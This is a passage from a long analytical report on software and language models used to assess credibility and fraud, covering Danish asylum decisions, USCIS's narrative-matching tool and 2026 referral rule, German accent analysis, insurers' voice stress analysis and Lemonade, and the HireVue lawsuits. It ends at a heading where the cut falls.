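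The researchers ran all 630 combinations of model and prompt on 70 of the first 73 decisions, having used the other three as examples. They ranked the results by macro F1, which stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the commonest label. For each label, F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of the decisions deserving that label that the model finds:

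F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The best combination of model and prompt used Microsoft's phi-4 and scored 90.5%, a surprising result because Microsoft says phi-4 is not intended for multilingual use. Explaining credibility assessment in the prompt clearly helped, but no prompt was best for every model. Splitting the task into two questions produced phi-4's best result but badly reduced the scores of Google's Gemma models. One Gemma model's score varied by more than 54 percentage points depending on the prompt.

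The researchers then tested the five most promising models, each with its three best prompts, on the 200 new decisions. Macro F1 for these 15 combinations ranged from 84.4% to 94.7%, with a median of 90.6%. Guessing the label from the outcome of the appeal scored 53%. The best combination labelled 94.5% of the decisions correctly and the median one 91.5%. On the first set of decisions, most of the smaller models did not reliably beat the guess from the outcome.

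### Where the models disagreed

Two combinations can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. The researchers compared two phi-4 combinations that used the same background text and matched the experts' labels about equally well. The kappa between these combinations was 0.91, lower than the 0.97 between the two experts. Across all 15 combinations, the lowest kappa between any two was 0.74.

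Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt can alter individual labels more than changing the model does. The evidence is shaky because the paper reports two different scores for a change of model. Its measure of how often a label switches between right and wrong is 0.05 in the text but 0.110 in one chart. The scores for a change of prompt ranged from 0.043 to 0.110, so the conclusion holds for several models if the figure in the text is right, but for none if the one in the chart is right.

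Every combination identified a credibility assessment at least once where the experts found none, but some identified every assessment the experts found. A majority vote of the 15 combinations was correct for 192 of the 200 decisions. More than half of the eight errors confused belief with disbelief. One of the experts reviewed the eight errors and judged four acceptable, two understandable and two unacceptable. Individually, each combination made at least one unacceptable error.

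In one of the acceptable cases, the board had refused a stateless man from Kuwait by quoting its decision about his mother, whom it did not believe. The experts had labelled his case "absent" because the board had not assessed his own account, but 14 of the 15 combinations labelled it "negative". Phi-4 applied the board's criticisms of the mother to the son in its written reasoning, and gave a confidence of 95%. The expert thought the "negative" label was defensible, since the son's claim rested on the same story. But attributing the mother's failings to the son would be a serious error in a summary that an official used to decide the son's case.

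Disagreement between the models helped identify which decisions needed expert review. All 15 combinations gave the same label to 145 of the 200 decisions, and the experts had chosen a different label for only one of these. If experts read only the other 55, they could label the whole set with little loss of accuracy. At the same rate, they would need to read about 3,000 of the 10,817 decisions downloaded from the board's website. However, the board publishes only a selection of its decisions, and a sample of 200 may not include every kind of difficult case.

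### Why one judge grants asylum more often than another

Large sets of labels could help researchers learn why similar applicants get different decisions. Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, argues that American immigration decisions depend more on who the judge is than on the facts, citing *Refugee Roulette*, a 2009 book by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues. They found that Colombian applicants at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. At one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, and others to as many as 68%.

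Grant rates do not show why judges disagree. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases, and one grants 40 and the other 20. The stricter judge may believe half as many applicants, or may believe just as many but demand more evidence of danger. Training about memory and trauma might help if the judges differ in how readily they believe applicants, but clearer legal guidance would be more useful if they differ in how much evidence they require. Labels like the Danish ones could separate the two explanations, because they record separately whether the decision-maker believed the applicant and what the outcome was.

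Researchers would also need to know who decided each case, and to confirm that the offices had not given certain judges the weaker claims. At the median accuracy, the models would mislabel about 920 of the 10,817 Danish decisions. Errors spread evenly across the decisions would mostly hide real differences between judges, but errors concentrated in one kind of case could create false differences. If models often confused relatives, for example, a judge who heard many family cases might appear unusually sceptical. Even with perfect labels, researchers could learn only that two judges differ, not which applicants told the truth.

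Frankel draws a bolder conclusion from the inconsistency of human decisions, arguing that AI has no motives of its own and could, with safeguards, protect applicants from prejudice and political pressure. He also expects a shrinking federal workforce to need such tools to process applications in reasonable time. But his own evidence shows that officials can adjust a tool to produce the results they want. Immigration officials have altered the software that assesses whether detained migrants can safely be released, so that it recommends detention more often. Frankel also observes that the Department of Homeland Security has used AI mainly to find reasons to refuse or remove people, for example by searching asylum applications for signs of fraud.

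### Searching American applications for copied stories

The tool, Asylum Text Analytics, belongs to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles asylum applications from people not already in deportation proceedings. ACT-IAC's *Asylum Text Analytics (ATA)*, an undated description from a forum for government and the technology industry, says the tool scans the narrative sections of application forms for common language patterns. It uses machine learning and "data graphing techniques" to identify fraud based on plagiarism. For example, a dishonest preparer might sell the same story of persecution to dozens of clients, and the officers who interview them might work in different cities and never see the resemblance.

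Frankel says the tool was in use in 2025. Neither he nor ACT-IAC gives an error rate, and their accounts don't establish whether asylum offices still use it in late 2026. ACT-IAC also doesn't explain how the tool measures resemblance or how much resemblance raises suspicion.

The program divides each story into sentences, and a language model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training arranges these numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program then compares two vectors, **a** and **b**, usually by cosine similarity:

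similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths means that only their direction affects the score. If the vectors were (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Vectors pointing in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

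Two sentences match if their score exceeds a threshold, and two applications might count as suspicious if enough of their sentences match. The program can then draw a graph in which each application is a point and lines connect suspicious pairs. Forty applications joined by many lines could all be the work of one preparer. Staff would read the matching stories and decide whether to refer the files to fraud investigators or tell the interviewing officer.

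The threshold determines which errors are common. A program that looks only for long runs of identical words misses copies that a preparer has reworded. Comparing vectors can catch the rewording, but it also matches honest accounts of similar events. "Soldiers came at night and took my father" and "My father was taken by soldiers during the night" have nearly the same meaning, and both may be true.

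A tool that flags matching asylum stories has an advantage over a lie detector, because anybody can check its result. An officer can compare two stories and see whether they match, but VeriPol's score for a robbery report could not have been confirmed this way. The disagreement is about why the stories match.

### Honest reasons for similar stories

People who fled the same attack will describe the same soldiers, date and burning houses. Members of one family may have lived through the same events. Former prisoners from the same jail may describe the same cells and methods of torture, and an officer would normally treat this similarity as support for their accounts.

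The person who writes the form can also make unrelated stories sound alike. A lawyer or charity worker who has prepared hundreds of applications will tend to reuse phrases, especially for what the law requires, such as why the applicant could not get help from the police. A translator may use the same English words for many different descriptions of a beating. Applicants who use the same AI program to improve their English may get the same stock expressions. Frankel warns that AI tools may make more errors on immigration applications, because many applicants are not writing in their native language or use words in unusual ways.

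Even deliberate copying does not prove that someone has no claim to asylum. A preparer may have replaced a client's true but brief account with a more dramatic one from another file, and a client who cannot read English might not know. Someone in real danger may copy a successful application because they fear their own words will not be good enough. An officer has reason to distrust such a document, but still needs to find out what happened to the person who signed it.

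According to Frankel, USCIS uses AI tools to label more asylum applications frivolous, and applicants wrongly given that label can lose other rights as well as asylum.

### What happens with 1.4 million files

Comparing each of *n* applications with every other means checking *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 pairs. The United States has roughly 1.4 million pending applications, which form about 980 billion pairs. If the tool wrongly matched only one pair in every billion, it would produce about 980 false matches, which could involve up to 1,960 people.

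Even one false match per million pairs would produce about 980,000 false matches. Each application would have 1.4 on average, and if these fell at random, about three quarters of applicants would have at least one. The problem grows if the program compares individual sentences. Comparing two 50-sentence stories involves 2,500 sentence pairs, so the full set of files would require about 2.5 quadrillion comparisons.

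False matches would be more common among people from the same town, prison or ethnic group, and among clients of the same charity. A developer who measured the error rate on randomly chosen applications would therefore underestimate the risk to these groups. Requiring several long matches would remove many of the accidental ones, and comparing only applications from the same country would reduce the number of pairs, but neither step would help people who had survived the same massacre and used the same translator.

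These calculations illustrate the scale of the task and do not estimate the tool's performance. To measure that, USCIS would have to investigate a sample of matches, for instance by interviewing the applicants, and publish how many had an innocent explanation.

### The July 2026 rule on referral without an interview

USCIS used to offer an interview to nearly everyone who applied to it for asylum. Since 28 July 2026, its rule *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026) has allowed officers to send some applicants straight to immigration court based on their papers. The rule applies to people with no other lawful basis for staying in the country. An officer can refer them if the law bars them from applying for or receiving asylum, if their claim fails on its merits, or if they do not deserve asylum as a matter of discretion. The government then starts deportation proceedings, in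 which they can present the claim again to a judge. USCIS must still interview applicants before it grants or denies asylum itself.

The rule says the asylum division could "electronically scan applications for certain parameters", such as the date of entry, the filing date and the results of security checks, and an officer would then review the file. It does not mention AI, machine learning or text analytics. Simple software can compare two dates, so this passage is no evidence that USCIS uses the narrative-matching tool to choose whom to refer. But the list of parameters is open-ended, and officers may consider "other relevant evidence" besides the application. Nothing in the rule expressly prevents them from considering a match found by the tool.

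USCIS defends the change mainly by citing its backlog. At the end of September 2025 it had 1,434,145 pending applications, and the average processing time had reached 7.3 years. Of these applications, 444,724 had no entry date or were filed more than a year after the applicant's last arrival. Filing that late normally bars a claim unless the person qualifies for an exception. USCIS expects that the rule could affect about 132,000 new applicants a year, not counting those it might refer because their claims look weak on the merits. It argues that interviewing clearly ineligible people delays decisions for everyone else.

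USCIS also argues that interviews rarely help people who applied late. It reports that, of the late applicants whom officers interviewed and referred to court, about 77% were referred because of the deadline. But this percentage leaves out everyone who persuaded the officer. The same table shows that, among apparently late applications filed over five years, USCIS granted 14,254 and referred 16,870. Grants made up 46% of these two outcomes, or 28% excluding applications filed in 2023, which had an unusually high number of grants. Some successful applicants may have had an exception that was obvious from their papers, and USCIS could still interview such people under the new rule. Even so, the figures do not support the idea that a late application almost always fails.

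### Explaining a match on paper

Suppose the tool matches a woman's application with three others because the same volunteer translated all four. In an interview, the officer could ask who helped her with the form, and ask about details that are not in the other stories, such as how she travelled to the next town or what her brother did afterwards. Her answers might remove the suspicion in a few minutes, or strengthen it.

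If the officer decides on the papers alone, the applicant may never learn that her story was matched to others. USCIS can request more evidence, but the rule does not require it to. New instructions will tell applicants that the original form and documents may be their only opportunity to make their case to the agency, but applicants cannot explain in advance why their stories resemble those in files they have never seen.

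The letter she receives may not help much. It must give the basis for the referral, but the new regulation requires an assessment of credibility only when USCIS denies a claim. USCIS says the change saves officers from writing about credibility when it played no part in the decision. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation that wants the rule withdrawn, objects that an officer could refer someone for lack of credibility without including an assessment. Under the rule, people referred as a matter of discretion should still receive a specific explanation of the factors for and against them. That explanation could reveal a suspected copy if the officer mentions it.

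The strongest point in the rule's favour is that a referral is less final than a refusal. The judge considers the claim afresh, and the applicant can offer new evidence and explain the match if the government's lawyer raises it. But in court the applicant faces an opposing lawyer and possible deportation, whereas an asylum interview is not adversarial. MALDEF quotes the agency's training material, which says the most effective way to obtain credible information is a non-adversarial approach that builds rapport. USCIS acknowledges that it may refer some people it would previously have granted asylum, though it expects this to be rare.

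The applicant may not get a full hearing in court either. Under a 2025 ruling that USCIS cites, a judge can reject an application without one if the facts it alleges, even when read as favourably as possible, would not qualify for asylum. A suspected match should not matter at that stage, because the judge is not deciding whether the story is true. But someone who left out an important fact, expecting to explain it in an interview, could lose before testifying.

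USCIS considered keeping a 30-minute interview for these cases but rejected the idea because even short interviews need scheduling, interpreters and officers' time, and because it thought testimony would be unlikely to change the result. That may be reasonable for someone whose papers plainly show that they applied too late and qualify for no exception, but it is a poor reason to skip the interview when a machine has found a resemblance, because often only the applicant can explain it. USCIS also decided against rejecting more incomplete forms at the outset, partly because vulnerable applicants may have trouble with reading, language or access to legal help. The same applicants will struggle to make a complete case in writing.

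Legal service providers and advocacy groups challenged the rule in federal court in Washington on 19 August, according to the Florence Project's *Immigrant Rights Groups Sue to Protect Due Process for Asylum Seekers* (2026). In their complaint, Immigration Equality (2026) and others call the applicant's testimony "the most critical evidence in an asylum case". Their argument does not depend on AI, but it is especially strong against any suspicion that arises from comparing documents.

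### Accents as evidence of origin in Germany

German officials speak to asylum applicants and also use software to analyse their speech. Many applicants arrive without a passport, and someone who claims to have fled Syria has a much weaker case if they come from a safer country. According to *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026), Germany was the first European country to use voice recognition to check claims about origin.

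The applicant describes a picture in their native language over a special telephone. The software records the description, compares the accent with stored voice samples and gives percentage estimates of the likely country of origin. Officials can use the result as additional evidence when documents are missing. They also ask about the applicant's village, local customs and political institutions, and compare the answers with what they know about the country.

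The German authorities have acknowledged a 15% margin of error. Vallorani reports no separate rates by language or dialect, and these could differ widely. If four fifths of speakers used well-recorded dialects with an error rate of 10%, and the rest used poorly recorded ones with a rate of 35%, the average would still be 15%. An officer who knew only the average would then trust the software far too much when assessing someone from a remote district.

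When the software contradicts an applicant's stated origin, it is less likely to be right if few applicants lie, as with a lie detector's flags. If 100 of 1,000 applicants gave a false origin, and the software misjudged 15% of both the truthful and the untruthful applicants, only 39% of its contradictions would be correct.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well the databases cover each dialect. The authorities bought a collection of Levantine Arabic recordings from the University of Pennsylvania, but they have not disclosed where most of the other samples came from. Vallorani adds that linguists do not fully know how people speak in some regions, and that speech can change quickly in places affected by conflict, such as Afghanistan. The software may therefore misidentify people from minority communities and remote areas.

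A more basic objection is that even a perfect analysis of an accent would not establish nationality. Dialects cross borders, and children learn to speak from the people around them. In one of the Danish rulings, the board granted asylum to an Afghan man who was born and raised in Iran and spoke Dari with an Iranian accent. In another, it accepted that a 16-year-old girl was a Somali citizen even though she had never been to Somalia and did not speak the language. Software might have correctly identified either person's language or accent and still indicated the wrong country.

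The older methods also have faults. The Danish board disbelieved the stateless man's mother partly because she could not name any nearby street except her own, or say where her father's grave was in relation to her home. An honest person with little schooling might have the same difficulty. For an applicant without documents, a voice result that supports their claim could be valuable, and it takes much less time than a series of questions about local geography.

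The result is most useful as a reason to ask further questions. If the software classifies the speech of an applicant who claims to be Syrian as Iraqi, an officer can ask where they grew up, what their parents spoke and how long they lived in a refugee camp. Vallorani worries that a percentage makes an uncertain comparison look objective. An officer who accepts the percentage too readily may treat a truthful answer to those questions as an excuse.

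## Voice analysis and AI fraud checks in insurance claims

British insurers began analysing claimants' voices for signs of lying in 2001, whereas German officials analyse asylum applicants' voices for signs of where they come from. Puckett reported in an insurance trade magazine that by about 2009 Digilog, the best-known supplier of the software, had 14 insurance customers, and that 25 local councils were using voice analysis on benefit claims. Insurers' newer AI tools mostly process documents, which can give an honest claimant something specific to answer.

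### What the call handler heard

Voice stress analysis, also called voice risk analysis in Britain, measures features of speech such as pitch, intensity and tiny tremors. According to The Conversation, muscles tighten under stress and vibrate faster, which raises the pitch of the voice. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) reports that most manufacturers claim to detect only the stress of trying to deceive. Like the polygraph, the software must distinguish that stress from the stress of an honest claimant who has just lost a car.

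Voice analysis software compared a claimant's later answers with a baseline taken from a few minutes of harmless questions at the start of the call. For the baseline, the insurer Esure asked callers to spell their names, on the theory that nobody can lie about a spelling.

*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) describes British trials of voice analysis software on benefit claims. When the software detected a risk, a message flashed on the handler's screen and a beep sounded in the earpiece. The handler had to continue with a fixed script and could not challenge the answer. At the end, the handler put the claimant on hold and considered the beeps together with "behaviours" such as playing for time, nervous laughter or aggression. Low-risk claims went through quickly. High-risk claimants might face a second call, a request for documents or a formal interview.

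Insurers often combined the software with demanding questions. Esure, which used it for 5% to 10% of claims, mostly stolen cars, had callers tell their story forwards, backwards and from the middle. The company said it would use voice readings only to direct investigations, never as evidence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Insurance claims line detects stress to fight fraud*.

Insurers were drawn to the software mainly by its speed. Provident Insurance said it cut most investigations from months to days. Before, a former detective might take a month to arrange a four-hour interview at the claimant's home. A manager at Highway Insurance told Insurance Times that the software was not a lie detector but a way of fast-tracking people, and that anyone who failed would have their claim processed as normal.

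Insurers also liked how many people withdrew their claims. According to Rossi, in *The truth will out*, about a quarter of Admiral customers who had reported a stolen vehicle withdrew the claim, and the share of motor claims withdrawn at Highway rose from 5% to 18%. At Provident, the share of claims rejected rose from 9% to 29%.

These increases may owe little to the voice readings. TCF Corporate, which relied on skilled interviewers, reported that its fraud detection rate for motor claims rose from 11.25% to 18.6% in one year. The Independent's *Insurance firm admits lie detectors just don't work* reports that Direct Line compared the software's results with its own investigators' findings for 12 months and dropped the software because the two often disagreed. Direct Line had told customers only that it was recording and monitoring their calls, so fear of a lie detector probably did little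 to help the software.

### Urine tests in an Oklahoma jail

An insurer's investigators can be wrong about who lied. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) describes a study that used urine tests, a much more reliable check. Researchers funded by the US Justice Department asked 319 men who had just arrived at an Oklahoma jail whether they had recently used marijuana, cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP, then took a urine sample from each man. They tested two programs, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), whose makers had approved the questions. Certified examiners from both companies also interpreted the recordings.

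On average, the programs flagged 15% of the men who lied and 8.5% of those who told the truth. The National Institute of Justice put their overall accuracy at about 50%, no better than chance. LVA's figures look slightly better. It flagged 21% of the liars and 5% of the truthful men, but still missed about four liars in five.

Such a tool would be of little use for fast-tracking claims. Admiral believed that about 20% of motor claims were fraudulent or exaggerated, or left out something important. At that rate, 200 of every 1,000 claims would be dishonest. Software with the jail study's average error rates would flag 30 of them, along with 68 of the 800 honest claims. Of the 902 claims left for the fast track, 170 (19%) would be dishonest, compared with about 20% if the insurer chose claims at random.

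Supporters of voice analysis had dismissed some laboratory tests because the volunteers had nothing to lose and so might have felt no stress. The jail study met this objection, and researchers at the University of Florida tried to meet it in the laboratory. In *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA*, Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues (2008) tested CVSA on 24 men and 24 women who held strong views on an issue. The researchers had them make sharply derogatory statements about that issue and used electric shocks to vary their stress.

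The shocks let the researchers test whether software could detect stress, whether or not the speaker was lying. *Stress and Deception in Speech* (Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues, 2009) reports the same team's test of the other program, which did not respond as expected to lies, truth or stress. Its rates of correct and false alarms also varied with the team that operated it.

### When people believe the machine works

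The jail study did find that fewer men lied about their drug use when they were told a computer would detect deceptive answers, an effect that would interest an insurer. Only 14% lied, compared with 40% in an earlier survey that the same researchers ran in the same jail without voice software. Both groups knew that the researchers would ask for a urine sample afterwards.

Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect. People decide whether to lie based on how likely they think they are to be caught, so the machine's real accuracy doesn't matter if they don't know it. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the two studies questioned different men and the earlier interview took 20 minutes instead of five. But the gap is large enough to suggest that belief in the machine made a difference.

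Admiral's procedure took advantage of this belief. The company told callers at the start that it would analyse what they said. If the software detected irregular stress, a handler called back, offered a chance to withdraw the claim and might suggest checking again that the car really had been stolen. This let a dishonest caller drop the claim without confessing. The insurer RSA got similar results from interviews without voice software. Some claimants then said they had found the missing items.

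A bluff can frighten honest people, however, and the National Institute of Justice's journal warned that it may stop working as word of the software's poor accuracy spreads. It also works only on people who notice it. In the British benefit trials, staff thought the vast majority of claimants paid little attention to the message about voice analysis, and most of the claimants researchers interviewed did not know the software had been used on them.

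### Why the British government gave up

The Department for Work and Pensions began testing voice analysis on benefit claims in 2007. The trials cost £2.16 million and gathered information from 45,000 calls, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. Five of the 23 pilots were judged successful. Three of the nine councils that tried it on new claims said it picked out risky callers without too many false alarms. One of the 12 that used it to review existing claims reported success.

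In a particularly useful check at Coventry and Doncaster councils, officers visited claimants marked as high risk in the first call to see whether they would reach the same conclusion. The officers did not know what the claimants had said in that call. They also followed up 5% of the fast-tracked cases, because investigating only the flagged claims would not show how many dishonest ones had been cleared.

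Staff liked the new process but trusted the software's beeps less than any other part of it. The software reacted to the wind, a television, a cough and sometimes the handler's own voice. Staff thought talking to claimants by phone helped most, followed by the script. Aberdeen once completed a claim 23 minutes after the call began, while the old process could take six to eight weeks. In Coventry, benefit officers outside the trial also started phoning people more often, without any voice software.

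The Department for Work and Pensions told a newspaper that voice analysis was not very good value for money. In its *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), the department said it could not conclude that the technology "worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment".

### Lemonade's claim videos

The American insurer Lemonade asks claimants to record a video on their phones explaining what happened. In May 2021 it said on Twitter that its AI analysed these videos for fraud and could pick up "non-verbal cues" that traditional insurers missed. It also said its chatbots collected up to 1,600 data points from a video of a customer answering 13 questions, according to Vice. Readers took this to mean that Lemonade judged honesty from people's faces, and AI researchers ridiculed the idea.

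Two days later Lemonade deleted the tweet, and a spokesperson admitted that writing it had been wrong (Vanian, 2021, *Insurance firm Lemonade backtracks on claims it uses A.I*). In its correction, Lemonade said the phrase poorly described its use of facial recognition to flag claims made by the same person under different identities. Human investigators then reviewed the matches. The company said nobody could infer fraudulent intentions from a face, an accent or emotions, and that it had never let AI reject a claim.

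Matching a face to earlier claims is very different from judging guilt from it, because an investigator can compare the two videos and a customer can prove who they are. But the correction did not rule out judging what people say. Lemonade's finance chief told Claims Journal (2021) that a claimant's description of a loss could provide clues to fraud, as could the words the claimant did not use. He did not say which words or how well the method worked.

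Critics also doubted Lemonade's promise about rejections. The company had told investors that its bot handled about a third of claims entirely without human involvement, though many of these may have been payments. When asked about denials, the finance chief gave examples such as a policy that had not yet started or a loss smaller than the deductible. Ordinary software can apply such rules without guessing whether anyone lied. According to Carlton Fields, a class action over the company's analysis of customer videos followed.

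### What insurers do with language models

Most insurers still make modest use of language models. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), published in February by EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two thirds were using generative AI, which produces new text or images, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. XBRL International's *Insurers moving fast on GenAI with guardrails in place* (2026) reports that they focused on internal work such as extracting data and processing documents. According to DLA Piper, some already had chatbots that gave information about claims and systems that summarised customers' calls, and wider use in claims and fraud detection is likely in three to five years.

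None of these uses requires judging truthfulness, though a call summary can distort a claimant's account just as an asylum summary can distort an applicant's. In the trade press, *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* (Davis, 2026) gives a similar picture of American insurers.

Insurers have a growing reason to check documents. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reports that anyone can now doctor a photograph or invent paperwork in a few taps, and that insurers say their defences have not kept pace. Executives at an industry conference in Las Vegas gave a similar warning, according to Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026).

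A language model can help check insurance claims for fraud without judging anyone's honesty. It might extract the number, date, registration plate and amount from a garage's invoice, which ordinary software then compares with earlier claims. If the same invoice number appears twice, an employee can look at both documents. The claimant can explain that the garage sent a corrected copy, or point out that the model misread a digit. An employee can check conflicting dates in the same way, though honest people often get dates wrong.

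Fraud findings based on photographs can be harder to check. A program may find that the same picture appeared in an older claim, which anyone can confirm. But it may report only that a picture is 85% likely to be fake, which gives an honest customer who cropped or brightened the image little specific evidence to dispute.

A score for how someone speaks or writes has the same problem, and the poor record of text-based lie detection gives little reason to trust such a score. Insurers already analyse tone of voice for other purposes. Lehtmets lists "call centre sentiment analysis", which estimates callers' moods, among the common uses of AI in selling insurance. A company that applied such scores to theft claims would in effect be reviving voice stress analysis.

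### Insurance rules on AI

American states regulate insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin is guidance on using AI in line with existing laws, including those on unfair and deceptive practices, and is not itself a law or regulation (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*). About half the states had adopted it in full or in part by April 2026, according to Hilton's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (2026).

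In March 2026, 12 states began testing questionnaires on insurers' use of AI. The questionnaires cover how much AI a company uses, how it manages the risks, and the details of its high-risk systems and their data, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) planned to collect answers until the end of September and release a revised version for comment that month, as Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reports. President Trump has signed an executive order for a single national AI framework, which could weaken the states' role. State insurance regulators maintain that federal law allows them to continue, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

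Answers to the questionnaires could show whether a company scores claimants on how they talk, but they go to regulators, so they are less help to someone whose claim has stalled.

### Stammering, delay and giving up

The best-documented worry about unequal treatment concerns people who stammer. In STAMMA's *Worries over Voice Risk Analysis to combat crime*, a British insurance broker who stammers describes calls with 10 to 15 key questions, in which hesitation counted against the caller and two bad scores usually meant high risk. If an honest caller has an independent one in four chance of hesitating at each of 12 questions, the chance of hesitating at least twice is 84%. With a one in ten chance at each question, it is still about a third.

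This is one broker's account from 2006, and it may not have been the software that penalised hesitation. In the benefit trials, handlers were trained to listen for suspicious pauses themselves. Staff sensibly excused people with speech impediments, strong accents or poor English when they thought the results would be unreliable, so the trials could not measure how such people would fare. The British charity STAMMA noted in 2019 that some insurers still used voice analysis, and that investigating someone more rigorously because of a stammer may breach the Equality Act.

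A claimant whose insurer refuses to pay can complain to the company. In Britain they can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free, and in the United States usually to the state's insurance department. Claimants can also sue. A refusal based on voice analysis should be hard to defend. Insurance Post's *Lie detectors* warned insurers that they might have to pay even fraudulent claims if they relied on the software without investigating further.

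Often, though, a flag delays a claim instead of leading to a refusal. Even if the insurer eventually pays in full, a family without a car or a habitable kitchen may have to borrow money during the investigation. The DWP, which now uses AI to flag benefit claims, has recognised a similar problem. According to Big Issue, the department used to suspend all flagged cases but no longer does so routinely.

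People who abandon their claims are the hardest to help, because they have no refusal to challenge. In one of the benefit trials, claimants rated high risk had 24 hours to call back, and those who didn't got one more chance by letter before the council cancelled the claim. Staff tended to assume that people who dropped out had something to hide. Adams and colleagues could not check this, because they were unable to interview anyone who had abandoned a claim after hearing about the software, or anyone it had wrongly flagged. All 43 claimants they interviewed had been rated low risk.

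## Honesty screening of job applicants

American employers have less freedom than insurers to test people for lying. In the 1980s many of them routinely gave applicants polygraph tests, and honest people lost jobs because they failed. Congress responded with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from asking applicants to take a lie detector test, using the results of one or penalising anyone for refusing.

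The Act exempts federal, state and local governments, so security agencies could go on testing people who need clearances. The exemptions for private employers are narrower. Firms that supply armoured cars or guards for sensitive sites may test certain applicants, as may companies that make or distribute controlled drugs. Any employer may ask an employee to take a test while investigating a particular loss, such as a theft, if it has good reason to suspect that person. These private exemptions cover only the polygraph, so they would not permit a newer kind of lie detector.

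### Software that reads only words

Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2024), a lie detector is a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or a "similar device" used to give a diagnostic opinion about someone's honesty. The federal regulation, published in the eCFR, also counts any system that uses voice stress analysis, even one that gives no opinion on honesty. An employer therefore could not avoid the ban on lie detectors by relabelling a stress reading as a measure of confidence.

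It is less clear whether the Act covers software that scores only a transcript. According to J. J. Keller's *Definitions*, the regulation's definition of a lie detector excludes written or oral "honesty" tests, "machine-scored or otherwise". An employer could argue that an interview is an oral test and that a language model is a new way of scoring it. An applicant could reply that an honesty test asks openly about things like theft, whereas a program that looks for lies in ordinary answers serves the same purpose as a polygraph. The employer probably has the better argument, because the devices named in the Act take readings from the body or the voice.

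Massachusetts has a broader law, which bans employers from using any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" to help detect deception or assess honesty. It also requires them to print a notice of the ban on every application form. Applicants have used this law to challenge AI interviews.

### Baker v. CVS

Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply chain job in Massachusetts around January 2021. CVS had him take a video interview on HireVue's platform, which records applicants as they answer set questions. He did not get the job. In April 2023 he filed a proposed class action in a state court, according to The Boston Globe's *A Milton resident’s lawsuit against CVS raises questions* (2023). The case later moved to federal court.

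Baker's *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) lists questions that applicants might face in HireVue interviews, including "What does integrity mean to you?" and one about what they would do if a colleague falsified reports. It alleges that HireVue sent recordings of the interviews to software from another company, Affectiva, which analysed faces and voices for signs of emotions such as fear and contempt. HireVue then allegedly gave employers an "employability score" for each applicant.

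The complaint's best evidence that this amounted to lie detection was a marketing post on HireVue's blog, which said that video interviewing could help employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". The evidence about CVS was weaker. A HireVue patent listed honesty and integrity among more than 20 competencies that an interview might cover, but the complaint does not show that CVS chose to score either.

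In *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, CVS asked the court to dismiss only the claim about the missing notice, arguing that applicants had no right to sue over it and that Baker had suffered no real harm. Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments on 16 February 2024. The law allows anyone "aggrieved" by a violation to sue, and she thought a notice would have led Baker to view the interview more critically. She added that applicants who never took a HireVue interview might be in a different position.

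Saris did not rule that the interview was a lie detector test. CVS had not challenged that part of the complaint, and at this stage she had to accept Baker's factual allegations as true. No court ever tested those allegations. On 17 July 2024 the two sides filed a *Notice of Tentative Settlement* (2024), which they expected to end the whole case. The settlement covered Baker alone, so the other applicants he had hoped to represent got nothing from it.

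### What HireVue did with faces

HireVue announced in January 2021, around the time Baker applied, that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. Baker's complaint quotes a law journal article that says the company had used facial expressions "up until recently". The complaint cites slides from a 2016 developer event to link HireVue to Affectiva. Even if Baker's sources were accurate, they would not show that any software analysed his face in 2021.

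When HireVue dropped facial analysis, it removed the part of its product with the weakest scientific basis. That part would now also be a legal problem in the EU, which bans most emotion inference at work. The change left open what else HireVue measured, since the passage quoted in the complaint also mentions intonation, speech inflection, eye contact and perceived enthusiasm. Mozart Saint Cyr, who applied to the bank JPMorgan in 2023 and 2024, later alleged that HireVue had used AI to analyse his language, tone and facial cues, according to Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal*. His allegation conflicts with the company's announcement, but the judge dismissed his lie detector claim without needing to decide which was right.

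### What the employer wanted to know

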